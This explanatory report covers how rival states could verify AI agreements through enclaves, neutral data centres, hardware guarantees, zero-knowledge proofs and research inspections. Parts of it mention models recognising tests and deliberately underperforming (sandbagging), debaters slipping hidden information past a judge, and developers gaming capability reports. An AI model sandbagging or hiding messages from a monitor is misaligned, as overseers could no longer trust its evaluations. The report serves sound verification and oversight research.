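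Confirming a violation does not establish who was responsible. A customer may have broken the rules on rented chips without the data centre owner's knowledge, or a company may have done so without its government's approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring owners and governments to report violations they discover. A government that reported a company would have some evidence of good faith, while one that stayed silent might be complicit. Baker and colleagues would first request clarification, then move to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown if doubts remained. Cankaya also proposes that the two sides agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing the anomaly to error or malice, but neither paper specifies what evidence would settle that question.

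### What exists, and what it might cost

Companies already use some parts of the system. Germany's stock exchange, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. The complete system was still a proposal as of Cankaya's June 2026 paper.

| Part | Progress |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use |
| Gateway that both rivals can check | Software simulation |
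| Exact re-running of AI work | Demonstrated on a small model |
| Memory checks | Early experiments |
| AI inspectors | Demonstrations, with resistance to deception still an open question |
| Isolated environment with rivals' computers | Proposed, with partial precedents in nuclear verification |

The simulated gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre can carry 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to close that gap, since other researchers have already cleaned network traffic at such speeds. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Specialists would then have to test it by attacking it. Building the device would not solve the problem of physically securing a whole data centre.

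Cankaya aims for monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it covers, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that would be less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. These figures are his guesses about what governments and companies would accept, not estimates of what monitoring would cost.

Storage should fit easily within that target. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, for a data centre with 100,000 chips answering customers' requests, hard drives for a year of the prover's records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. They used deliberately wasteful assumptions, so the real figure could be much lower. The estimate excludes the isolated computers, the guards and the inspectors, and nobody has yet run the whole system for long enough to know what those would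 cost.

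## How far can sealed computing and zero-knowledge proofs protect both sides?

The isolated computers in Cankaya's design would mainly check how a data centre had used its chips. An agreement may also need to establish what a particular model can do. Suppose the compliance claim is "this model passed the agreed biology test". The test has 100 questions about making dangerous pathogens, and a model passes if it answers no more than 20 correctly. The prover wants to hide the model's weights. The verifier wants to hide the questions because they contain dangerous knowledge and the prover could train its model to get them wrong.

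Normally one side has to take the risk. Either the verifier hands over its questions or the prover hands over its model.

### Running the test in a sealed computer

Confidential computing runs code in a protected part of a processor, called an enclave, which encrypts the data it is working on. If the protection works, even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. Before sending anything secret, each side needs evidence that the enclave is real and running the right program. A process called attestation provides this evidence.

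Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, explain how to verify which software an enclave is running. The hardware holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a record of each layer of software, from the code that starts the machine to the application. A checking service, usually run by the chip maker or cloud company, confirms that the signature is genuine. Each side then compares the record with the software it approved. If somebody has changed a line of the program, the record no longer matches and neither side sends its secrets. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, use the same method for private conversations with a cloud model. The user's computer and the enclave agree on a temporary encryption key, and they exchange encrypted messages only after the enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 in confidential mode.

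For the biology test, both sides would read and approve the testing program. The prover would send encrypted weights, the verifier would send encrypted questions, and the enclave would release only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to read the program carefully because attestation shows only which program ran. A program that copied the weights into its output would still receive a valid attestation. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, an enclave doesn't by itself hide each side's material from the other, so the parties have to build a procedure on top of it.

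#### What the pilots tested

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried such a procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Each organisation uploaded its material and an invented version in the same format. A researcher used the invented versions to write the test code, which both organisations reviewed and signed. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then received the real material, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

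With everybody on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The enclave itself slows computation by less than 5 per cent, according to Trask and colleagues.

But none of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot therefore tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation, and it provides little evidence about whether the enclave would have kept a valuable secret. Trask and colleagues add that a large model needs many enclaves working together, and that the timing of messages between them might reveal something about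 the model.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by using real confidential material. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined says Google could not see the model's responses either.

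This was a real advance on the 2024 pilot, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and was already on sale. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on the hardware to keep out Google, which owned both the machine and the model they were testing. This may be good enough for a commercial benchmark. The US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

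#### Would it hold against a major state?

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand attacks by the United States or China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains why commercial security tends to fall short. Chip companies hurry to release products before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing, and their customers can rarely judge how secure a chip is.

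A state that hosts the enclave can also open the machine and study it for as long as it likes. If it found the signing key, it could make an unprotected computer produce a valid attestation, wait for the other side to send its secrets, and copy them.

Who makes the hardware matters for the same reason. If a Chinese developer's model took the biology test on Nvidia hardware, China would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the keys. Trask and colleagues note that anybody could run the checking service, so the parties need not rely on Nvidia or Microsoft to run it. They still need a provider they both trust.

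### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose that states rely on a neutral data centre, which both have checked and would oversee, instead of trusting a company. Simple verification hardware in the prover's ordinary data centres would create cryptographic commitments while the work runs. The prover would later take the underlying records to the neutral data centre, where computers would confirm that the records match the commitments, run the agreed checks and release the result.

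In the biology example, the prover would commit to its model when training ended. Months later, it would bring an encrypted copy to the neutral site, and the verifier would bring its questions. The commitment prevents the prover from substituting a weaker model for the test. Without it, the enclave would test whatever model the prover loaded, and the result would not show whether that model was the one in use.

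The site could be small. Running a trained model takes roughly two operations per weight for each word-piece, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to give 100 answers of 1,000 word-pieces each. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could do that much arithmetic in about eight minutes, although storing the model would take several chips.

The neutral site may not need the same kinds of chips as the prover. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce the rounding that makes AI chips give different answers. This would help a verifier confirm that a committed model produced an answer in the prover's records.

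Harack points out that both sides can inspect every byte of a program and confirm that it stores only what it needs, but nobody can make a human inspector forget. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Both states would know exactly how the building and the software worked, and only the test questions and the model would stay hidden.

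The prover would still have to bring its most valuable model into a building that its rival's guards also occupy, and if the protection failed once, the rival could steal the weights. Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many sites, and still judged that states could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. But Baker and colleagues list research problems that need significant progress before states could rely on such schemes.

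### Guarantees inside the chips

Another proposal, which Aarne and Petrie call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the checking device beside each AI chip. A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure would make verifiable claims about what the chip has done, and could restrict what the chip does in future. For instance, it could allow the chip to run only models that had passed the biology test. This would address a weakness of any one-off test, that the prover could pass with one model and then use another.

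Rival states would need to trust the guarantee processor itself. They might adapt an existing design, but that design could contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If the states designed the processor together, each could ask the other to justify every choice.

States that couldn't cooperate so closely could duplicate the parts. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. The enclosures could be nested, with each bloc responsible for one. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosure for its rival's chips, since it would want that enclosure to be very hard to open. Swapping the processors this way wouldn't work, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips.

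Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Sampling would therefore help enforce an agreement's limits on large training runs, because a large forbidden run would require many compromised devices. It would protect the developer's weights much less, because an attacker might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model, and the chance of finding that device is 0.1 per cent. Other safeguards would have to prevent theft.

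### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can use mathematics to remove much of the need for trusted hardware. They apply the idea that physicists adapted for warheads to an AI model's calculations. For the biology test, a proof would work as follows.

1. The prover sends the verifier a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights.
2. The verifier sends the questions.
3. The prover runs the model, grades the answers by an agreed method, and calculates a proof that the committed weights produce a score of 20 or less.
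4. The verifier checks the proof. It learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights.

A short proof can cover billions of multiplications because many proof systems turn the whole calculation into an equation between two polynomials. If the prover has falsified any step, the polynomials differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so the verifier can pick a point at random and check whether they agree there. If the degree is a million and there are 2⁶¹ possible points, a false claim has less than a one in two trillion chance of passing. The prover mixes in random numbers so that the values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the weights.

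Researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI for several years. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites proofs that a network produced a given answer, first for image classifiers and later for large language models. It also cites proofs about training, which could show that certain data and code produced the committed weights. Other proofs can show, without revealing the model or people's data, that the model treats groups of people fairly.

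#### The cost of a proof

Calculating a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 1,000 times as much. Proving the result of the biology test would then require about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which 100 of the chips in the earlier example could perform in under an hour and a half. But proving a training run that took 90 days on 10,000 chips would take the same 10,000 chips almost 250 years. A verifier might therefore be able to ask for proofs about particular answers long before it could ask for a proof of a whole training run.

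#### The prover sees the questions

In this version of the biology test, the prover itself has to run the questions through the model, so the proof keeps the model secret but not the questions. The commitment in the first step stops the prover from training that model on the questions, but the prover could keep them and train its next model to pass. The verifier could therefore use each set of questions only once, and could hardly use any that contained dangerous knowledge.

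| Approach to the biology test | Does it hide the questions from the prover? | Does it hide the weights from the verifier? | What do the two sides have to trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, and protection against whoever holds the machine |
| Neutral data centre | Yes | Yes | Commitments made earlier, and a building they guard together |
| Guarantee processors | Only if the test also runs in sealed hardware | Yes | Processors and enclosures that they designed together or duplicated |
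| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | The mathematics and the proof software |

Even a zero-knowledge system reveals some information once a company deploys it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial AI services, lists everything an outsider could still learn, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, which such services already disclose, and the times when the provider updates its model. The design avoids numbering requests in sequence because customers could use the numbers to work out how busy the service was. A rival could still use the update times to learn when a new model had arrived.

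### When the answer comes from a laboratory

The biology test has so far had answers that a computer can grade. A more realistic test might ask the model to design a laboratory procedure, which someone would have to carry out to learn whether it worked. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* uses the term "oracle" for an outside source, such as a laboratory, a doctor's judgement or a database, whose answers neither the prover nor the verifier can calculate.

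The paper gives the example of a company that claims its secret drug molecule has certain properties. A possible partner wants to confirm this before investing. The partner needs a sample to get an independent laboratory test, but anyone with a sample can work out the structure.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that no general method can avoid this problem. For example, a company might claim to know a molecule that passes all 20 of a set of laboratory tests. If there are about a million possible molecules, and each has an even chance of passing any one test, there is about a 37 per cent chance that no such molecule exists.

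A dishonest company could pick any molecule, pretend it had passed every test, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send about a molecule that had passed. The partner could tell the difference only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which would require knowing which one it was. Any procedure that reliably catches the dishonest company must therefore reveal the honest company's molecule. The actual proof uses far too many possibilities for the partner to try them all.

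The result applies even to weak privacy, where the verifier may learn parts of the secret as long as it can't recover the whole. Giving the verifier more computing time doesn't help, and neither does debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together are in the same position as the partner.

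The theorem shows that no single method works for every claim of this type. It assumes that test results are as random as coin tosses, whereas real molecules with similar structures often behave alike. Some claims about experiments may still allow a private check, but someone would have to find a method for each one.

#### A laboratory that signs its results

In the paper's workaround, the laboratory digitally signs every result, and the signature covers both what it tested and what it found. The company keeps the signed results to itself and gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a full set and that the results support its claim. The partner can check the proof without contacting the laboratory or learning what the molecule is. The method works for any computation of this kind, on the standard assumption that nobody can find two records with the same hash.

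However, the company does not keep the secret entirely to itself, because the laboratory sees the molecule. The laboratory also has to be honest and keep its signing key safe. In a commercial deal, the two sides can usually find a laboratory with a reputation to protect. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on one for the biology test, because its staff would see dangerous procedures and learn what a rival's best model could do. The staff would be in much the same position as the neutral monitors that Iraq was supposed to trust.

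An experiment also needs more than signatures. The laboratory must make sure that it carried out the procedure the model designed and not a harmless substitute. The compliance claim must specify which procedures count, or the prover could submit 50 procedures and show the verifier only the 10 that failed. When the oracle is a database or another model, trusted hardware could provide the signatures, but the proof would then depend on the same kind of enclave whose security is in doubt.

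### What the answers themselves reveal

Even a perfect device has to release a result. If the prover's model fails the biology test, the rival learns that the model has dangerous knowledge of biology. A prover with a military interest in biology might want to hide that.

Repeated pass-or-fail results can reveal much more than a single one. A verifier that could choose a new pass mark each time would need at most seven results to find a model's exact score on a 100-question test. It would start at 50 and halve the range of possible scores after each result. The agreement could prevent this by fixing the pass mark. But if the prover's models were tested every month, its rival would still see when one first failed, and so learn roughly when the prover had made a breakthrough.

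One way to limit leakage is to cap the number of questions a verifier can ask. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in an enclave with a company's files. The auditor reads everything but gives the verifier only signed true-or-false answers. The verifier can ask questions that are hard to express as a calculation, but the answers are only as reliable as the auditor. The cap keeps leakage to about 80 bits a session, where one bit is the information in a true-or-false answer when both are equally likely.

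Eighty bits is very little compared with a model's weights, but it could be enough to reveal an algorithmic secret. Four yes-or-no questions can identify which of 16 known designs a developer uses, so 80 bits could reveal 20 choices of that kind. Twelve sessions a year could reveal 240 choices. An agreement would need to limit the number of bits released in each session and in total, as well as what the questions could be about.

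It is harder to limit what leaks through a conversation than through yes-or-no answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debates in which one participant slightly varies its statements to pass on hidden information. The leakage grows with the length of the exchange. The judge can still reach the right decision almost as often as it would without the leak, so checking the accuracy of its decisions would not expose the problem. A prover can also reveal information to the verifier by ending a session early, for example by stopping the biology test after a particular question.

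Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure demonstrated a way to measure and reduce information leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not in a whole monitoring system. A hostile state could still combine the verification results with satellite pictures, power records and laboratory hiring news, none of which the protocol controls.

#### Proving the wrong thing

The wording of a claim can reveal the secret before anyone tests the claim. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which concerns proofs that a hidden system meets a public specification, warns that a detailed enough specification may fit only one possible system, so anyone could reconstruct the system from it, however good the cryptography. Similarly, a developer that agreed to prove it had followed a particular safety recipe in training would have to keep its best ideas out of the public description of the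 recipe.

A vaguer claim keeps more information secret but may establish less. The biology test could be out of date, or the model could have recognised it as a test and deliberately answered badly. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open problems of model evaluation. An enclave would report the low score accurately, and a zero-knowledge proof would show beyond reasonable doubt that the model had produced it, but neither would show whether the model could have done better.

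## Would verification catch a breakthrough that needs little computing power?

A test in a sealed computer works only on a model that the prover has declared. A model that took little computation to train may not have to be declared, and a new training method isn't a model. A small team could develop either one on hardware that nobody would notice.

### How far below the thresholds do narrow systems fall?

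AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind published the system and did not develop it covertly, but it shows how small an important specialised model can be. According to *FastFold* (2022), AlphaFold 2 has only 93 million weights, which would take up about 190 megabytes at two bytes each.

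Its training took about 50,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and cost about $80,000, according to the blogger couteiral in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. An A100 can perform roughly 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training would have taken about 2 × 10²² operations, and even at full speed, fewer than 6 × 10²².

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. AlphaFold 2 used about 450 times less computation than the EU threshold and 4,500 times less than California's. Both thresholds also apply only to general-purpose models, so a protein model might fall outside them however much computation it used.

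Other biological models fall short too. The table includes two small ones from *ProtModernBERT* (2026) and a much larger one from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. For comparison, it also includes DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from January 2025, with a figure from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

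| Model | Training operations | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁵ | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M (proteins) | About 10²¹ | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| ProtBERT (proteins) | 6 × 10²¹ | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | About 2 × 10²² | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Governments can set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on a dangerous subject. A US executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. xTrimoPGLM-100B used six times that amount, but AlphaFold 2 would still have been exempt. Galactica-120B, a language model that used more than 10²³ operations and learned partly from biological data, would probably have been exempt too,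 because most of its training data was not biological. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations could learn from every known protein sequence and still not be subject to the lower threshold. To enforce such a rule, a verifier would have to examine the training data, which is largely unnecessary when it only counts operations.

### Why training thresholds weaken

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a slower rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, at which the same fall would take five years. The verifier would also have to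 look for smaller sites, because after four years at the faster rate, about 120 chips could do the work of 10,000. Current methods rarely find hidden sites that small.

If progress were steady, the parties could lower the threshold on a schedule. Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a developer kept a method like that secret, it could train a much more capable model under the old limit, and the verifier wouldn't know that the limit needed to change.

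Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of attempts, and a simple program can check whether an answer is correct. If the model makes 300 attempts, it has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. The extra computation doesn't count towards the training total, so the model stays as far below the threshold as before.

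### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

An agreement that limited only computing power would become less effective as methods improved. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could also verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, but leaves open which kinds. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed such a ban, but he is uncertain how easily countries could verify one.

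Detection is difficult partly because many ideas can be developed with few chips. Scher cites a study of the methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Scher drew possible checks from precedent, related fields and how AI research works, then left out the least promising and kept 28. He sorted these into four groups by target and ranked the checks only within each group, weighing drawbacks, such as lost privacy, against likely effectiveness. The ranking is an informal judgement.

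| Target | Number of mechanisms | Highest-ranked | Could it reveal an idea that nobody has run on a declared chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Yes, through people and their files |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code | Yes, if staff write it down or discuss it with an auditor |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods | No |
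| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the creation of AI that can do AI research | No, but it may leave fewer people able to have the idea |

Only the first two groups apply directly to ideas, though two of the 12 mechanisms for declared organisations concern chip design and manufacture. Five of the 28 mechanisms, such as public statements by leaders that covert work is a serious offence, aren't verification in the usual sense, but Scher includes them because they could still give a rival more confidence.

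Reviewing training can catch an idea later, when its owners try to profit from it. A covert team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to build a leading general model. Under an agreement, inspectors would probably be watching all the largest clusters and could notice something new in the training code. But a team that wanted only a narrow system on the scale of AlphaFold 2 could both find the method and train the system on its hidden chips.

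Reviewers can recognise a new method only if they know the existing ones, and leading developers have never published some of theirs. When the agreement began, a developer would have to show reviewers these methods, which are legitimate secrets, to prove that they were old, or risk an accusation of illegal research when it used them.

### What people and records give away

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Governments could start both without new technology. He points to the US financial regulator as a model for rewards. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

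Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 members, the chance that at least one will report it that year is 87 per cent. With five members, it is about 10 per cent. The leaders of such a small team can also choose people they trust.

To be believed, an employee who reports a violation may have to explain what the project is doing, including methods that the agreement allows. If the employee is mistaken about what the agreement forbids, a rival learns a legitimate secret even though no violation occurred.

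Interviews let the verifier question researchers who would never volunteer information. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people can advance the most capable models. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Their draft agreement would also track where researchers with relevant experience work. A group of specialists who all left their jobs for an unknown employer would attract attention, but a rival could use the same records to see whom to recruit and which legitimate projects were growing.

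Even good interviewers would suspect many innocent people. Suppose ten of 5,000 researchers belong to a covert project, and interviewers suspect half of them along with 2 per cent of everyone else. They would suspect about 105 people, of whom five were cheating. To clear the other 100, the verifier would probably want to see their files. Scher suggests lie detectors as a further check, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

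A state worried about its secrets could send an official to sit in on each interview, as the draft allows. The official could stop questions about permitted work but might also discourage honest answers, as a company observer might at an evaluator's interview.

Research records contain more information than anyone would give in an interview. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and show selected records to inspectors on request. These records also describe failed experiments, so a rival who read them could avoid repeating the mistakes. Registering research plans in advance would reveal even more, because the verifier would learn what a laboratory considered promising before the laboratory knew whether it worked.

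Scher's preferred remedy is an AI reviewer that reads all the code and reports only what matters for compliance. His example of such a report is that the code "implements a novel training algorithm". That would keep the method secret but reveal that a breakthrough exists, which may be what the prover most wants to hide.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would limit both computation and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and, at first, be the only members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The inspectors could examine all the code and data and would allow only methods on an approved list. Countries would have to declare every cluster with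 more than 16 H100-equivalents.

These limits are far stricter than current law, but a small project could still evade them. Under the draft, a run on AlphaFold 2's scale would need approval. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, an operator willing to break that rule could complete the run in about 40 days on 16 H100-equivalents, a cluster small enough to be legal without being declared.

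The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general abilities. Most narrow breakthroughs would therefore be legal. The exemption suits an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but such an agreement would be little help to a state worried about a rival's secret system for a single military task.

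The exemption for applications would also be hard to check. A team working on drugs might find a method that makes every kind of model cheaper to train. The draft calls for each country to provide a secure way to report such accidental discoveries and to share the reports with a research division that includes a representative of every member country. A scientist who reported the method would therefore reveal it to every member country.

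Secrets could also spread through the coalition's other channels. The draft requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and says that reports on researchers should keep sensitive details confidential where possible. But the coalition's technical staff would have to pass everything they received, including whistleblowers' reports, to the United States and China without filtering it. The draft also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent an employee from making such a report. If an American employee described a company's unpublished method to the technical staff, they would have to pass the description to China.

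#### Challenge inspections

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in one country. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors.

However, the council could order an inspection only by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites, which no state can do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A veto would hide a violation just as well as it would protect a real secret. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts, and blocking an inspection would presumably make the other side more suspicious.

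Inspections are better at finding hardware than ideas. Staff would struggle to remove a large cluster of chips within a day while officials watched the gates, but they could delete their notes on a new method and still remember it. Inspectors would also depend on an informant or a spy to tell them which office a small team was using. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large covert effort, but they acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

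### Why a developer's own report proves little

Capability reporting could cover a breakthrough that needs little computing power, because the duty to report need not depend on how much the developer used. But the developer usually controls the evidence, so it can choose tests in areas where its model is weak and leave out the area where the model has improved.

A developer can also choose how much effort to put into a test. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its developer could truthfully report a success rate of 1 per cent with one attempt, or 95 per cent with 300. Better tools or a little extra training could raise the score further. A developer that dislikes a result can also describe the model as an unfinished experiment and postpone the official test. SB 53 gives developers some of this freedom over their summaries of internal risks.

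An algorithmic secret may not appear in a capability report. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model for a tenth of the cost, the model's score doesn't change, so an accurate report would omit the laboratory's most important discovery.

Outside testing would only partly help. Scher suggests that if an agreement had frozen both computation and research, an unexplained rise in models' scores could be a sign of cheating. But evaluators can't test a model that a covert project has hidden. Researchers also can't reliably predict how capable a model should be from the resources that went into it, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Scher concludes that test scores can't provide "definitive evidence", only a reason to investigate.

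#### Making reports harder to manipulate

Fixed test dates would stop a developer from choosing when a result counts. With a test every three months, a new capability that the test could detect could go unreported for at most three months, and for six weeks on average. The rule would have to cover the most capable copy of a model the developer had saved, finished or not, because otherwise the developer could delay finishing a model until the day after a test. The agreement would also have to specify the subjects tested, the tools allowed and the number of attempts. Regular results would help a rival work out when a breakthrough happened, so a developer would have more reason to accept this schedule if only its own regulator saw the results.

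Committed records would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Each week, the developer could send the verifier a hash of its saved models and of the logs from every test, including tests it didn't plan to report. The hash would keep the logs private but make any later changes to them detectable. Since a developer could still run a test without logging it, the records would work best alongside legal protection for staff who report unlogged tests.

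Suppose an employee tells the verifier that a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities in the second week of March. The verifier can demand the log for that week and check it against the hash. If the log is missing, the developer has to explain why. The employee only has to name a date and a test, not copy documents or explain how the model works. Whistleblowing therefore leaks less information, although the developer still has to open one week's records.

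Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. US law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements are cheap and reveal almost no secrets, but he thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would be more useful in a company where some of the staff didn't want to hide the research.

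### What a small project may still need

A clever idea alone is seldom enough to advance general AI. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large models. Some of the most valuable methods also bring a different benefit at large scale than at small scale. A team with eight hidden chips may therefore have an important discovery without knowing it, and would need a cluster that is much easier to detect to find out.

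Narrow scientific systems may need scarce data instead. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. According to Epoch AI, the data bank held about 213,000 structures and was growing by only 6.5 per cent a year, because the experiments are slow and painstaking. A state that wanted similar data on secret pathogens or military materials would have to produce it. That would take laboratories, instruments and specialist staff, which intelligence agencies have long experience of looking for.

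Still, anyone can download the Protein Data Bank, so even data that took decades to collect may not be an obstacle to a secret project. AI can also supply some of the missing data. DeepMind's database of predicted structures has about 1,000 times as many entries as the experimental one, although predictions can't fully replace experiments. couteiral doubts that a shortage of data now holds the field back, given how much money the leading companies could spend on collecting more.

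Outsiders might also notice a system when its owner uses it on a large scale, but running a narrow model can take very little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that AlphaFold needs between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations to predict the structures of 559 proteins. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that in four to 42 minutes. Turning the predictions into a drug or a weapon would take laboratory work, which a verifier might notice. A system for breaking into computers may not need a laboratory, and its owner could practise on copies of ordinary software, so outsiders might observe nothing before an attack.

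## What terms could make a leader accept being monitored?

A country that leads in AI might refuse monitoring even if nobody could use it to steal anything. A sealed computer can protect a method, but its results may still show rivals that the country is ahead. They may then speed up their own work, cut off the country's supplies or, in an extreme case, attack before the lead grows.

Leaders sometimes publicize a lead. After the September 2026 summit, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported. Chinese officials can dismiss a boast like that as politics, but a verified report would be much harder to dismiss. Whether a leader should fear such a report depends on what rivals would do with reliable information.

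### Is a race safer when rivals know where they stand?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. The model includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

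Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that number. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its margin over the other team, because the laggard gains nothing by losing and would give up all its safety work to win. A leader with a margin of 0.2 therefore has to reduce its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead.

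| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
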